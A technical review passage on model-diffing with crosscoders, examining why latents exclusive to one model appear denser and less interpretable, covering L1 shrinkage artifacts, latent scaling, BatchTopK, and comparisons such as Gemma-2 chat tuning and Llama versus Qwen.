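Jiralerspong and Bricken also tracked recovery during training, using 2,048 latents, one for each concept. Exclusive concepts lagged behind shared ones under all three designs, but by less in the dedicated feature crosscoder. This suggests that shared concepts take up many of the available latents early in training unless some are reserved for exclusive ones.

Exclusive latents could be dense even in a large dictionary if crosscoders learn exclusive concepts later than shared ones. Sparse autoencoders learn common concepts first. If crosscoders do too and training stops early, the exclusive latents will mostly represent common concepts, while the shared latents will already include rarer ones. The difference in density should then shrink with further training.

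Real crosscoders may be much more vulnerable to this than the toy ones. The average toy concept occurs between 2 and 8 million times in the 800 million pairs. On real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs and a far larger dictionary, so the average latent fires about 150,000 times. Measuring densities at several points in training would test the idea, but their curves only show which concepts the crosscoder has recovered.

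### A handicap for designated shared latents

The crosscoder with designated shared latents differs in several ways from the one Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed. Their version weakens the L1 penalty on the designated latents. BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, so Jiralerspong and Bricken gave those latents a larger allowance of activations instead. They tried multipliers of 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, and kept 2 because it recovered the most concepts.

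Doubling the allowance is probably a milder change than cutting the penalty to a tenth or a fifth. If the average latent fires on 1% of data points, a designated one would fire on about 2%. At that rate, the designated latents probably fire too rarely to rebuild shared concepts from many small contributions, which is what happens in the worked example for the original method.

The designated set also takes up a larger share of the dictionary, 10% instead of 4%, although Jiralerspong and Bricken say they follow the original work. In a dictionary of 1,024 latents, that is 102 latents, as many as there are exclusive concepts. If the designated latents aren't useful, losing those places will hurt small dictionaries most, and those are also where the new design had its largest lead.

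The designated latents probably weren't very useful here. The appendix defines them as having the same decoder vector in both models and makes no exception for the toy data. But the affine map gives each shared concept nearly perpendicular directions in the two models, so one vector can't fit both.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. Take a shared concept of size 1 whose directions in the two models have a cosine of $c$. Without a sparsity cost, a latent with two separate decoder vectors can remove all of the squared error, which is 2 in total. The best single vector points halfway between the two directions and removes only

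$$1+c$$

In a fine-tuned pair, $c$ is usually close to 1, so almost nothing is lost. In the toy data, $c$ is close to 0, so the designated latent removes half of the error. Its cosine with the concept is then about 0.71 in each model, below the 0.8 needed for recovery, so even the best possible designated latent for a shared concept would count as a failure.

The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how designated shared latents perform on fine-tuned pairs, the use Mishra-Sharma and colleagues designed them for. For some separately trained pairs, tying isn't possible because the two models' activations differ in size. Those of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, have 2,880 dimensions, while those of the DeepSeek model that Jiralerspong and Bricken compare it with have 4,096. The new design's lead over the standard crosscoder is better evidence, because the standard crosscoder has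 two free decoder vectors for every latent.

A fairer test would keep the concepts' directions the same in both models, or rotate them only slightly. It would also let some shared concepts occur at different times in the two models, since fine-tuning may cause that. The new design might do worse there. In preliminary experiments on base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", which are similar exclusive latents in both models, and they say their method can struggle with such pairs.

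### Recall is not density

Jiralerspong and Bricken don't report the densities of exclusive and shared latents in the toy model, or how many concepts each latent responds to. We can't infer either from higher recall, because a crosscoder could recover every exclusive concept and still have many other exclusive latents that are dense and polysemantic.

The false positives come closest to measuring polysemanticity. A latent that merges two perpendicular concepts equally has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it matches neither and counts as a false positive. But a latent that has learned nothing coherent can also count as one, and some latents that mix concepts do not. A latent with a cosine of 0.85 to one concept counts as a recovery, although it can have a cosine of 0.53 with a second, perpendicular concept.

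Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a low detection score might identify latents in real models that match no concept. This would work for incoherent latents, but a merged latent could still score well if one of its concepts dominates its strongest activations.

The same synthetic data could test the competition argument more directly. The appendix lists recovery by concept frequency as a metric, which would show whether the missed exclusive concepts are the rare ones, but the paper presents no results for it. Comparing latent densities would also help. Because the decay factor covers such a narrow range, selection under a twofold frequency cut-off would make the typical exclusive latent only about 1.4 times as dense as the typical shared one. Imperfect co-activation can't add to the gap, because shared concepts always occur in both models at once in this data. If exclusive latents in a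 fully trained standard crosscoder were still several times as dense, merging would be the most likely explanation.

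## Whether the uninterpretable latents are exclusive at all

The competition argument depends on the assumption that an exclusive latent represents something only one of the models has. In real models, researchers can judge exclusivity only from the decoder vectors, and Minder and colleagues argue that the L1 penalty can shrink one model's decoder vector to zero even when both models have the concept. If so, many of the uninterpretable latents might not represent differences between the models.

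"Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning" describes two ways a latent can look exclusive to one model when it isn't: complete shrinkage and latent decoupling. Both can affect either model, but the paper focuses on chat-only latents, whose decoder vectors for the base model have a norm close to zero.

### Complete shrinkage

Complete shrinkage can happen when a concept is weaker in one model than in the other. The separate L1 penalty on each decoder vector can then shrink the weaker model's vector to zero.

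Suppose a concept has size 0.3 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, and $\lambda$ is 0.2 as before. The best contribution to each reconstruction is $\lambda/2$ smaller than the concept, which leaves 0.2 for the chat model and nothing for the base model. The latent looks perfectly exclusive to the chat model, although the base model has the concept at a third of the strength. The base model's 0.1 stays in its reconstruction error.

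### Latent decoupling

In latent decoupling, the base model's reconstruction includes the concept, but through other latents. The simplest case is the tie between one shared latent and two exclusive ones. Minder and colleagues also consider a concept that the two models use on overlapping but different sets of tokens.

Suppose both models represent a concept on 100 tokens, only the chat model represents it on another 20, and only the base model represents it on another 10. The clearest solution is one shared latent, one chat-only latent and one base-only latent. But the crosscoder can get the same reconstructions from two latents, one that fires on all 120 tokens where the chat model represents the concept and one that fires on all 110 tokens where the base model does.

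| | Three latents | Two latents |
|---|---|---|
| Total activations | 130 | 230 |
| L1 penalty (one decoder vector on one token = 1) | 230 | 230 |
| Tokens on which the chat-only latent fires | 20 | 120 |

The L1 penalty is the same for the two-latent and three-latent solutions, so limited space in the dictionary would favour the two-latent one. BatchTopK limits the number of activations, so it favours the three-latent solution if the dictionary has room for the third latent.

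Decoupling makes the chat-only latent six times as dense in this example, because the latent also fires on the 100 tokens where both models have the concept. But decoupling doesn't obviously make the latent harder to interpret. If the shared concept was clear, a latent that follows it in the chat model alone should be clear too.

### Latent scaling

To detect these artifacts, Minder and colleagues test how well a chat-only latent could explain the base model's activations if it were allowed to contribute to them. This method is called latent scaling. It takes the latent's activation and its chat decoder vector, and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a target vector $y$ from one of the models:

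$$\beta_i=\arg\min_\beta\ \mathbb{E}_x\big\|\beta f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{chat}}-y(x)\big\|^2=\frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i(x)\,d_i^{\text{chat}}\cdot y(x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[f_i(x)^2\big]\,\|d_i^{\text{chat}}\|^2}$$

They compute $\beta$ for both models and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the latent explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it fits both equally well. The choice of target separates the two artifacts:

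- For the error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$, the target is what remains of a model's activations after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high value indicates complete shrinkage.
- For the reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$, the target is the crosscoder's reconstruction of the model. A high value indicates latent decoupling.

In the shrinkage example, the error ratio is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33, and the reconstruction ratio is 0. In the decoupling example with two latents, the base reconstruction contains the concept on 100 of the 120 tokens where the chat-only latent fires. The reconstruction ratio is therefore 0.83, and the error ratio is about 0.

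Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. The cut-offs are above zero because directions overlap in superposition, so even a truly chat-specific latent can fit the base model's activations a little. The second cut-off is fairly lenient, because a latent would pass it even if the base model represented the same concept on 40% of the tokens where the latent fires.

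### The two crosscoders on Gemma-2 2B

Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on activations from layer 13 of Gemma-2 2B and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active on the average token. The training text contained 100 million tokens of web pages and 100 million tokens of chat logs.

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the test for being truly chat-specific. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5. Most of the 134 chat-only latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder passed.

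The results were similar for other fine-tuned pairs. In the table, a latent counts as falsely exclusive if its latent scaling ratio is above 0.6, a more lenient standard than the test above.

| Fine-tuned pair | L1: exclusive to the newer model | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive to the newer model | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67% | 134 | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 50% | 97 | 13% |
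| Llama-3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58% | 17 | 12% |
| Gemma-2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 96% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more training | 59 | 98% | 0 | none to test |

The false share was highest for the two narrower kinds of fine-tuning, which probably changed the models least. *Delta-Crosscoder*, which also studies narrow fine-tuning, cites both artifacts as its reason for using BatchTopK.

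BatchTopK has fewer false latents partly because it has far fewer exclusive latents. To compare equal numbers of latents from each crosscoder, Minder and colleagues took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norm for the chat model. Of these, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. At least 167 of the 301 didn't meet the usual cut-off for relative decoder norm, so the cut-off misses some chat-specific latents even under BatchTopK.

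They also tested which latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They added selected latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from the chat model's own. On the first nine tokens they measured in each reply, adding the half of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed only 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher relative norms did no better than the other half. When they ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the top half did almost as well as the top half from BatchTopK.

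The L1 crosscoder does learn real differences, but the relative norm is a poor way to identify them. A stricter cut-off may make this worse, since complete shrinkage produces a decoder vector of exactly zero, which passes any cut-off. Minder and colleagues describe five interpretable chat-only latents from the L1 crosscoder, such as one for questions about Gemma itself. By relative norm, all five rank below 1,900th among the 3,176, and four would fail the 0.95 cut-off that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used in Anthropic's comparison. Five hand-picked latents can't establish a rule, but that cut-off may have kept artifacts and excluded some of the more interpretable latents.

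### Detection scores

In the L1 crosscoder, the chat-only latents most affected by the two artifacts had clearly lower detection scores. Those least affected scored about as well as similar latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder. Among the 3,176 BatchTopK latents, scores were not lower for the latents more affected by the artifacts.

This is better evidence than the hand inspection behind Anthropic's claim about polysemanticity, because it covers thousands of latents and uses a fixed test. However, 3,042 of the BatchTopK latents, or 96%, aren't exclusive by the usual cut-off. The even scores suggest that BatchTopK's exclusive latents are about as interpretable as those that only lean towards the chat model. But the sample has so few exclusive latents that an average over many latents could hide a moderate difference.

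We also can't tell from the scores which artifact goes with poor interpretability, because Minder and colleagues ordered the latents by the two ratios combined. Shared latents are usually easier to interpret, so a latent shouldn't be hard to interpret just because it falsely appears exclusive. Decoupling also seems to produce few closely matching pairs. Only 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9, and these pairs cover about 3% of the chat-only latents. The other decoupled latents may correspond to combinations of several base latents, which could be harder to describe.

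### Why shrinkage and density go together

In the L1 crosscoder, a latent's density is closely related to complete shrinkage. How often a latent fires has a rank correlation of 0.83 with its error ratio and 0.46 with its reconstruction ratio, where 1 would mean that the two measures rank the latents identically. Minder and colleagues found no such correlation in the BatchTopK crosscoder.

The earlier calculations suggest why. Complete shrinkage can remove only contributions smaller than $\lambda/2$, which is 0.1 with the usual numbers. If the error ratio is 0.5, the concept's size in the base model is at most 0.1, so its size in the chat model is at most 0.2. Concepts with high error ratios are therefore weak in both models.

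When latents are scarce, a weak concept gets one only if it is very common. The concept with sizes 0.3 and 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.04 each time it occurs, while a shared concept of size 1 lowers it by 1.62, so the weak concept has to be about 40 times as common to get a latent. Shrinkage would then make that latent look exclusive, and the latent would be dense because the concept is so common.

This could explain a gap much larger than the twofold one that competition produces when all concepts are equally strong. It also gives a reason to expect exclusive latents to represent weaker concepts on average, because shrinkage adds weak shared concepts to the exclusive group. A faint signal spread over many tokens may also be hard to describe, although the calculation doesn't show that the signal mixes several concepts.

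### How far this counts against the capacity argument

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues obtained more interpretable exclusive latents by adding designated shared latents. BatchTopK had a similar effect without them. Its dictionary was the same size as the L1 crosscoder's and almost certainly still too small to represent every feature in the models. The improvement is therefore good evidence that having too few latents isn't the only cause of poor interpretability.

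BatchTopK could also have relieved the shortage slightly by merging pairs of exclusive latents into shared ones. The L1 crosscoder had only 1,437 base-only latents, so even if every one was half of a split concept, merging the halves would free just 2% of the dictionary.

BatchTopK removes the penalty on decoder length, but it also favours shared latents, so a weak exclusive latent may rarely rank high enough to fire. BatchTopK might therefore leave out some of the faint signals that an L1 crosscoder represents with uninterpretable exclusive latents, rather than represent them more clearly.

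The variant that selected activations separately for each model supports this, because the extra chat-only latents it produced were more affected by decoupling. So competition between latents seems to prevent some of the artifacts, and the absence of a penalty on decoder length can't explain the whole reduction.

A cleaner test would train L1 crosscoders of several sizes on the same pair of models and keep only the exclusive latents that pass latent scaling. If these latents became denser and less interpretable as the dictionary shrank, limited dictionary capacity would matter even for real differences between the models. If they stayed sparse and interpretable, the artifacts would be the better explanation.

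### Latents for the chat template

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the exclusive latents are also often denser than the shared ones, although latent scaling reveals few artifacts. One explanation that doesn't involve artifacts is that 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, which structure a conversation.

Many of these latents have a clear meaning. One fires after the model has refused a request, and 97% of its activations are on template tokens. Another responds to requests for detailed information, and 93% of its activations are on template tokens. The chat model seems to gather information about the conversation at these tokens, so a latent can represent something specific and still fire mostly on the same few tokens.

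Template tokens also account for much of the difference in behaviour between the two models. Minder and colleagues replaced the base model's activations with the chat model's on template tokens only. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the most chat-specific half of the latents did.

A rough calculation shows how much density this could explain. Suppose half of the text is chat, and each request and its reply take up 200 tokens, ten of which are template tokens. Template tokens are then 2.5% of the text, so a latent that fires on a tenth of them has a density of 0.25%, nearly twice the dictionary's average of 0.14%. To reach ten times the average, it would have to fire on more than half of all template tokens, which is unlikely for a latent that represents one kind of request.

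The template could explain a modest gap in density, but probably not a tenfold one unless many latents respond to the template itself. Recomputing the densities without template tokens would show how much the template contributes.

### Dense latents that have a meaning

Research on ordinary sparse autoencoders suggests that a dense latent can be meaningful even when its activations look confusing. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in autoencoders trained on Gemma-2 2B. When they removed the directions of these latents from the model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left, it learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of sparser latents had no such effect. The density therefore seems to come from the model's activations and not from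 how the autoencoder was trained.

Some of these latents track a token's position in a sentence, paragraph or document. Others distinguish content words from function words, or affect how certain the model is about the next token. A model needs this information at almost every token, so it makes sense that the latents are dense.

Another group, which Sun and colleagues call context-binding latents, could easily be mistaken for polysemantic latents because each one follows one topic in one document and an unrelated topic in the next. The researchers steered the model by adding these latents' directions while it generated text, then asked a language model to match the generated text to passages on which the latents fire. For the 11 pairs of latents where steering worked best, the language model found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when the passages came from the same document, but 53 to 80% when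 they came from other documents. Three of these pairs are from layer 13, which Minder and colleagues used for their crosscoders.

The standard detection test would probably give such latents low scores, because it checks whether one description fits passages from many documents. But Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the latents represent some general property that is hard to name. They explain less than half of the dense latents they found, and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparser concepts.

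Dense latents also tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives this from the autoencoder's training objective. A latent's activation can't be negative, so the best solution uses one latent for a sparse factor but two opposite latents for a dense one. This fits the observation that dense latents never fire on more than half of the tokens. Someone who reads only one latent of a pair sees only half of the factor it represents.

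The individual latents may be somewhat arbitrary. A workshop paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reports that autoencoders trained from different random starting points find the same space of dense directions but divide it into different latents. So the space could be meaningful even if none of its latents is easy to interpret.

Training settings can also produce dense latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), autoencoders trained on the small model GPT-2 learned many dense latents when 512 could be active at once, and these seemed noticeably less interpretable. That limit is two thirds of the number of dimensions in GPT-2's activations. The crosscoders on Gemma-2 2B had a much smaller fraction, about 100 active latents for 2,304 dimensions, so the limit probably doesn't explain why their exclusive latents are dense.

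These findings apply only partly to exclusive latents. A latent with ten times the average density in the Gemma-2 2B crosscoders would fire on about 1.4% of tokens, far below the 10% threshold for dense latents in this research. The base and chat models should also both have signals such as a token's position, so latents that track these signals would make the shared group denser, unless an artifact of the L1 penalty made those latents look exclusive.

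They are still a reason not to treat low density as a goal in itself. *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* proposes a penalty on frequent latents. One commenter objected that such latents might together span a real dense space. Breaking them into sparser latents could raise interpretability scores while describing the model less accurately. The same risk applies to designated shared latents, because Mishra-Sharma and colleagues chose their settings by how closely the densities of exclusive and shared latents matched.

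## Pairs of models trained separately

If the density gap comes from how a crosscoder allocates its latents, it should also appear when neither model was fine-tuned from the other. But two models trained from scratch can represent the same concept in unrelated directions, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps most of the base model's directions.

### A mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary network

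Chaudhari and colleagues trained two five-layer language models on the same set of about one billion tokens, split equally among scientific papers, computer code and simple English stories. One was a mixture-of-experts model, and the other was an ordinary network, in which every token passes through all the parameters. Both used the same number of parameters on each token. The paper calls the ordinary network "dense", a term unrelated to the density of latents.

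They trained a crosscoder on the outputs of the third layer and sorted its latents with their loose cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7.

| Group | Latents | Share of total | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model | 910 | 4% | higher than shared |
| Exclusive to the ordinary network | 3,226 | 14% | lower than shared |
| Shared | 18,940 | 82% | – |

The pattern from fine-tuned pairs therefore held on one side and reversed on the other. Chaudhari and colleagues note this contrast, but they credit both the earlier density finding and designated shared latents to the 2024 report by Lindsey and colleagues. Both actually come from the 2025 update by Mishra-Sharma and colleagues.

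Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the mixture-of-experts model has fewer but more specialized latents. The density result doesn't obviously support this, because a latent that fires on more tokens would normally seem less specialized.

### Why the penalty ratio had to change

Chaudhari and colleagues first used a standard crosscoder. It classed many latents as shared although each one's two decoder vectors were almost perpendicular, which they took as a sign that the crosscoder overestimates what the models have in common. They may be right, but this is weak evidence, since even a concept that both models represent equally well could easily have almost perpendicular decoder vectors.

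They then added designated shared latents. The penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 that had worked for Mishra-Sharma and colleagues led to too many active latents and poor reconstructions, and they needed a ratio of about 0.7. They hypothesize that the shared latents need a stronger penalty because activations differ more between separately trained models than within a fine-tuned pair.

A more specific reason may be that the decoder vectors are tied. Tying assumes that a concept has the same direction in both models. When it doesn't, a single vector fits poorly, as in the second synthetic test. Under a very weak penalty, many designated latents could then fire on each token even if each improves the reconstruction only a little. With the loss as printed, a ratio of 0.7 raises a designated latent's penalty to 35% of an ordinary shared latent's, compared with 5 to 10% at the original settings. Letting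 the two decoder vectors point in different directions would test this explanation.

The best crosscoder used both designated shared latents and BatchTopK, and explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. BatchTopK normally replaces the L1 penalty, and the paper doesn't explain how the ratio of 0.7 applies to this crosscoder.

Some of the other shared latents in this crosscoder had decoder vectors for the two models that pointed in exactly opposite directions. This is unlikely to be chance, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost never opposite. Tying could be the cause. If a designated latent adds a vector $d$ to both models, and an ordinary latent adds $d$ to model A and $-d$ to model B, their sum is $2d$ in A and nothing in B. Together the two latents would represent something exclusive to A, but each would count as shared.

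### Density on one side only

A difference in activation scale could explain part of the asymmetry between the two models. Chaudhari and colleagues don't mention rescaling the activations. If one model's activations are smaller, its exclusive latents reduce the total error by less, so the crosscoder tends to learn them only for that model's more common concepts.

Suppose the mixture-of-experts model's activations are 70% as large as the ordinary network's. With the numbers used earlier for BatchTopK, including the threshold that stops exclusive latents from firing on weak occurrences, the mixture-of-experts model's typical exclusive latent would be about 2.1 times as dense as the typical shared one, while the ordinary network's would be only 1.2 times as dense. The ordinary network would also have about 1.8 times as many exclusive latents, even if both models had the same number of exclusive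 concepts.

Work on other shared dictionaries suggests that differences in activation scale between models are a concern. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four small models from different families in *SharedSAE*. They rescaled each model's latent activations before summing them to choose which latents fire, because otherwise the model with the largest activations would dominate the choice.

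If scale were the only factor, the ordinary network's exclusive latents would still be slightly denser than the shared ones. The designated latents could explain the reversal. They count as shared, and their weaker sparsity constraint lets them fire often, which raises the shared group's density. Comparing the exclusive latents with only the other shared latents would show how much the designated latents contribute to the reversal.

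The dense latents of the mixture-of-experts model could also have clear meanings. Its training spread tokens evenly over the experts, so a latent that tracks which expert processed a token could fire on a large share of tokens, though there are probably far fewer experts than the 910 exclusive latents. A latent for one of the three kinds of text could fire on up to a third of all tokens. Inspecting the latents would show whether they have clear meanings.

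### Llama against Qwen

Jiralerspong and Bricken worked with much larger models. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and then GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Half of the text they used came from the web and half from chat logs.

These models split text into tokens differently. For example, "1989" may be a single token in one model and two tokens, "198" and "9", in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore match stretches of tokens that spell the same text and take each model's activations at the last token. The procedure skips special tokens, so latents for the chat template can't make the exclusive latents denser here, which they might do in Gemma-2 2B. These pairs would therefore be a useful test of the density gap, but the paper doesn't compare the densities of exclusive and shared latents.

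The standard crosscoder found few clearly exclusive latents. The 500 most Llama-specific latents had an average relative norm of 0.89, and the 500 most Qwen-specific latents averaged 0.17. At those averages, the shorter decoder vector is about 13% as long as the longer one for the Llama group and about 20% for the Qwen group. Under Minder and colleagues' cut-offs, fewer than 250 of the 131,072 latents (less than 0.2%) would be exclusive to Qwen. The chat-only share in their BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma-2 2B was about the same.

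Llama and Qwen presumably differ far more than a base model and its chat version, yet the shares of exclusive latents are similar. This suggests that a standard BatchTopK crosscoder finds few exclusive latents for any pair of models, as expected from its preference for shared latents.

### How many reserved latents are readable

Jiralerspong and Bricken report an average detection score of about 87.8% for both the standard crosscoder and the dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves latents for each model in advance. Both explained about 82% of the variance. But 90% of the latents in the dedicated feature crosscoder are shared, so the exclusive ones could score quite differently without changing the average much.

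The appendix gives separate figures for the reserved latents, about 6,550 per model. A latent counts as dead if it hasn't fired for ten million tokens, and as interpretable if it passes the detection test.

| Reserved for | Dead | Interpretable, out of all | Interpretable, out of live ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 9.5% | 78.3% | 86.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.0% | 63.1% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 82.3% | 82.6% |
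| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 83.5% | 83.5% |

Between 13% and 20% of the live exclusive latents fail the test, which is much better than the early reports on fine-tuned pairs would suggest. The paper doesn't give the percentage for shared latents, so the result doesn't show that exclusive latents are as readable as shared ones.

The test is also easy to pass, since it compares a latent's strongest activations with random text. One Qwen-exclusive latent fires on text about the persecution of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, and also on text about objectivist philosophy, which puts individual rights above collective interests. Jiralerspong and Bricken count it among their interpretable examples. The two subjects are loosely connected by politics, but a stricter reader could call the latent polysemantic.

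About 5% of all latents in the dedicated feature crosscoder for Llama and Qwen are dead. If that figure and the table describe the same training run, about 15% of the reserved latents are dead, compared with 4% of the shared ones. Llama's reserve in particular seems to have had more latents than it needed, although latents can also die when training fails to find a use for them. If the competition argument is right, exclusive latents in a reserve with spare room shouldn't be unusually dense, which would be simple to check by measuring their densities.

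### Testing exclusivity by steering

A reserved latent is exclusive by construction, so its decoder vectors can't show whether the other model has the same concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken devised an exclusivity score that works in four steps:

1. They train a direct linear map from one model's activations to the other's, without using the crosscoder.
2. They use the map to translate a latent's decoder vector into the other model's space.
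3. They add the original vector to the first model's activations and the translated one to the second's while each model answers open questions, such as "What's on your mind?"
4. Claude rates how similar the two effects are, from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating.

A score of 5 therefore means that the latent's effect didn't carry over at all. The reserved latents' scores clustered near 5. For the standard crosscoder, the 500 most extreme latents on each side were tested, and many scored only 1. Shared latents had almost identical scores under both designs.

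This supports the new design, but the scores leave out the latents that are hardest to explain. Before scoring, Jiralerspong and Bricken removed every latent that was dead, failed the detection test or had no clear effect on the model's answers. The scores therefore don't show whether the uninterpretable exclusive latents are really exclusive, which Minder and colleagues did test in fine-tuned pairs.

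A high score can also mean that the translation failed. In one example, a latent made Llama write about floating islands, while the translated vector made Qwen repeat phrases about "the user", though Qwen presumably has some representation of islands. A random sample of latents with perfect scores includes Llama latents for hiking trails and severe winter weather, and Qwen latents for leap years and a web programming framework. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that the other model has no matching direction that can be found with a linear map, not that it lacks the concept.

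### Readable latents that mark no difference

Jiralerspong and Bricken say that most of the exclusive latents capture no meaningful difference in behaviour. Among the exceptions, one Qwen latent controls whether the model censors itself and repeats Chinese government positions, and one in GPT-OSS-20B controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text.

To find such cases, they asked Claude to flag latents related to potentially harmful content. It flagged 251 of the 5,129 interpretable latents exclusive to Qwen and 351 of the 4,133 exclusive to Llama. Most of the flagged latents concern general subjects such as violence, hacking and sexual content, and both models often have similar ones. The GPT-OSS and DeepSeek comparison had the same kind of duplicates. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the same likeness between the two sides in fine-tuned pairs. The numbers aren't evidence for or against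 a symmetry, because the design reserves equally many latents for each model.

Both models in a pair refuse in similar ways when asked about these subjects. Jiralerspong and Bricken suspect that the models produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms, or that the crosscoder failed to align the two versions. Imperfect co-activation would be a natural form of the first explanation. Each model might detect hacking, for example, on somewhat different tokens.

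This implies that in standard L1 crosscoders, the density gap from splitting should be smaller for separately trained models than for a model and its fine-tuned version. Concepts probably coincide less often in separately trained models, and by the earlier calculation, the less often a concept coincides in the two models, the less common it has to be before splitting it lowers the loss.

### Larger reserves and narrower latents

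Jiralerspong and Bricken also varied how much of the dictionary they reserved for each model in the Llama and Qwen pair. This is the closest thing to a test of capacity on real, separately trained models. With 1% reserved for each model, they found one broad Qwen latent for Chinese government control, covering the Communist Party, the Cultural Revolution, protests and state surveillance. With 3%, they also found one for Chinese infrastructure lending. With 5%, the first run had separate latents for Hong Kong, Taiwan, lending, Falun Gong and the origins of COVID-19.

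The standard crosscoder had only a broad latent for authoritarian governments, including those of China and North Korea. It ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so someone who read only the 500 most extreme latents would have missed it.

This fits the idea that a shortage of places produces broad exclusive latents. But the merged subjects are closely related, so the broad latents are still easy to interpret, unlike the latents that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described as firing on seemingly unrelated contexts. The broad latent also appeared in the 5% runs, so the narrow latents didn't simply replace it.

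Chance also had a large effect. Two more runs with a 5% reserve each missed some of the narrow latents, and the 1% and 3% reserves had only one run each. Anthropic reports that the main Chinese government latent appeared in all five runs and the Llama latent for American exceptionalism in four. The five runs aren't exact repeats because they include all three reserve sizes, but they show that the most prominent differences can still appear when the reserve size changes.

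### How much depends on the method

The same models can yield very different numbers of one-sided latents depending on how the shared dictionary is trained. When Ognev and colleagues trained their dictionary on the four small models, all four used most latents about equally. With two earlier methods, most latents were strongly one-sided for at least one pair of models. The new method's loss rewards reconstructing one model from another's latents, which encourages the models to use latents more evenly.

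They also trained a crosscoder on the four models. It explained 57% of the variance on average, compared with 83% for separate sparse autoencoders. For Google's Gemma-3, the crosscoder explained only 23%. If a crosscoder reconstructs a model this badly, finding few latents exclusive to that model would be poor evidence that the model has few features of its own.

A control from another field could help separate real differences from artifacts. *ChronoLens* (2026) uses crosscoders to study how language changes over time. It compares each crosscoder with a "null" crosscoder, because latents can look specific to one condition even when the conditions don't differ systematically. The real crosscoder passes only if it has at least twice as many specific latents as the null crosscoder.

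A suitable control for the mixture-of-experts comparison would be two copies of the ordinary network trained from different random starting points. Because the architecture and text are the same, any latents exclusive to one copy would come from chance differences in training or from the crosscoder. If those latents were also denser than the shared ones, that would show that a density gap can arise without any systematic difference between the models.
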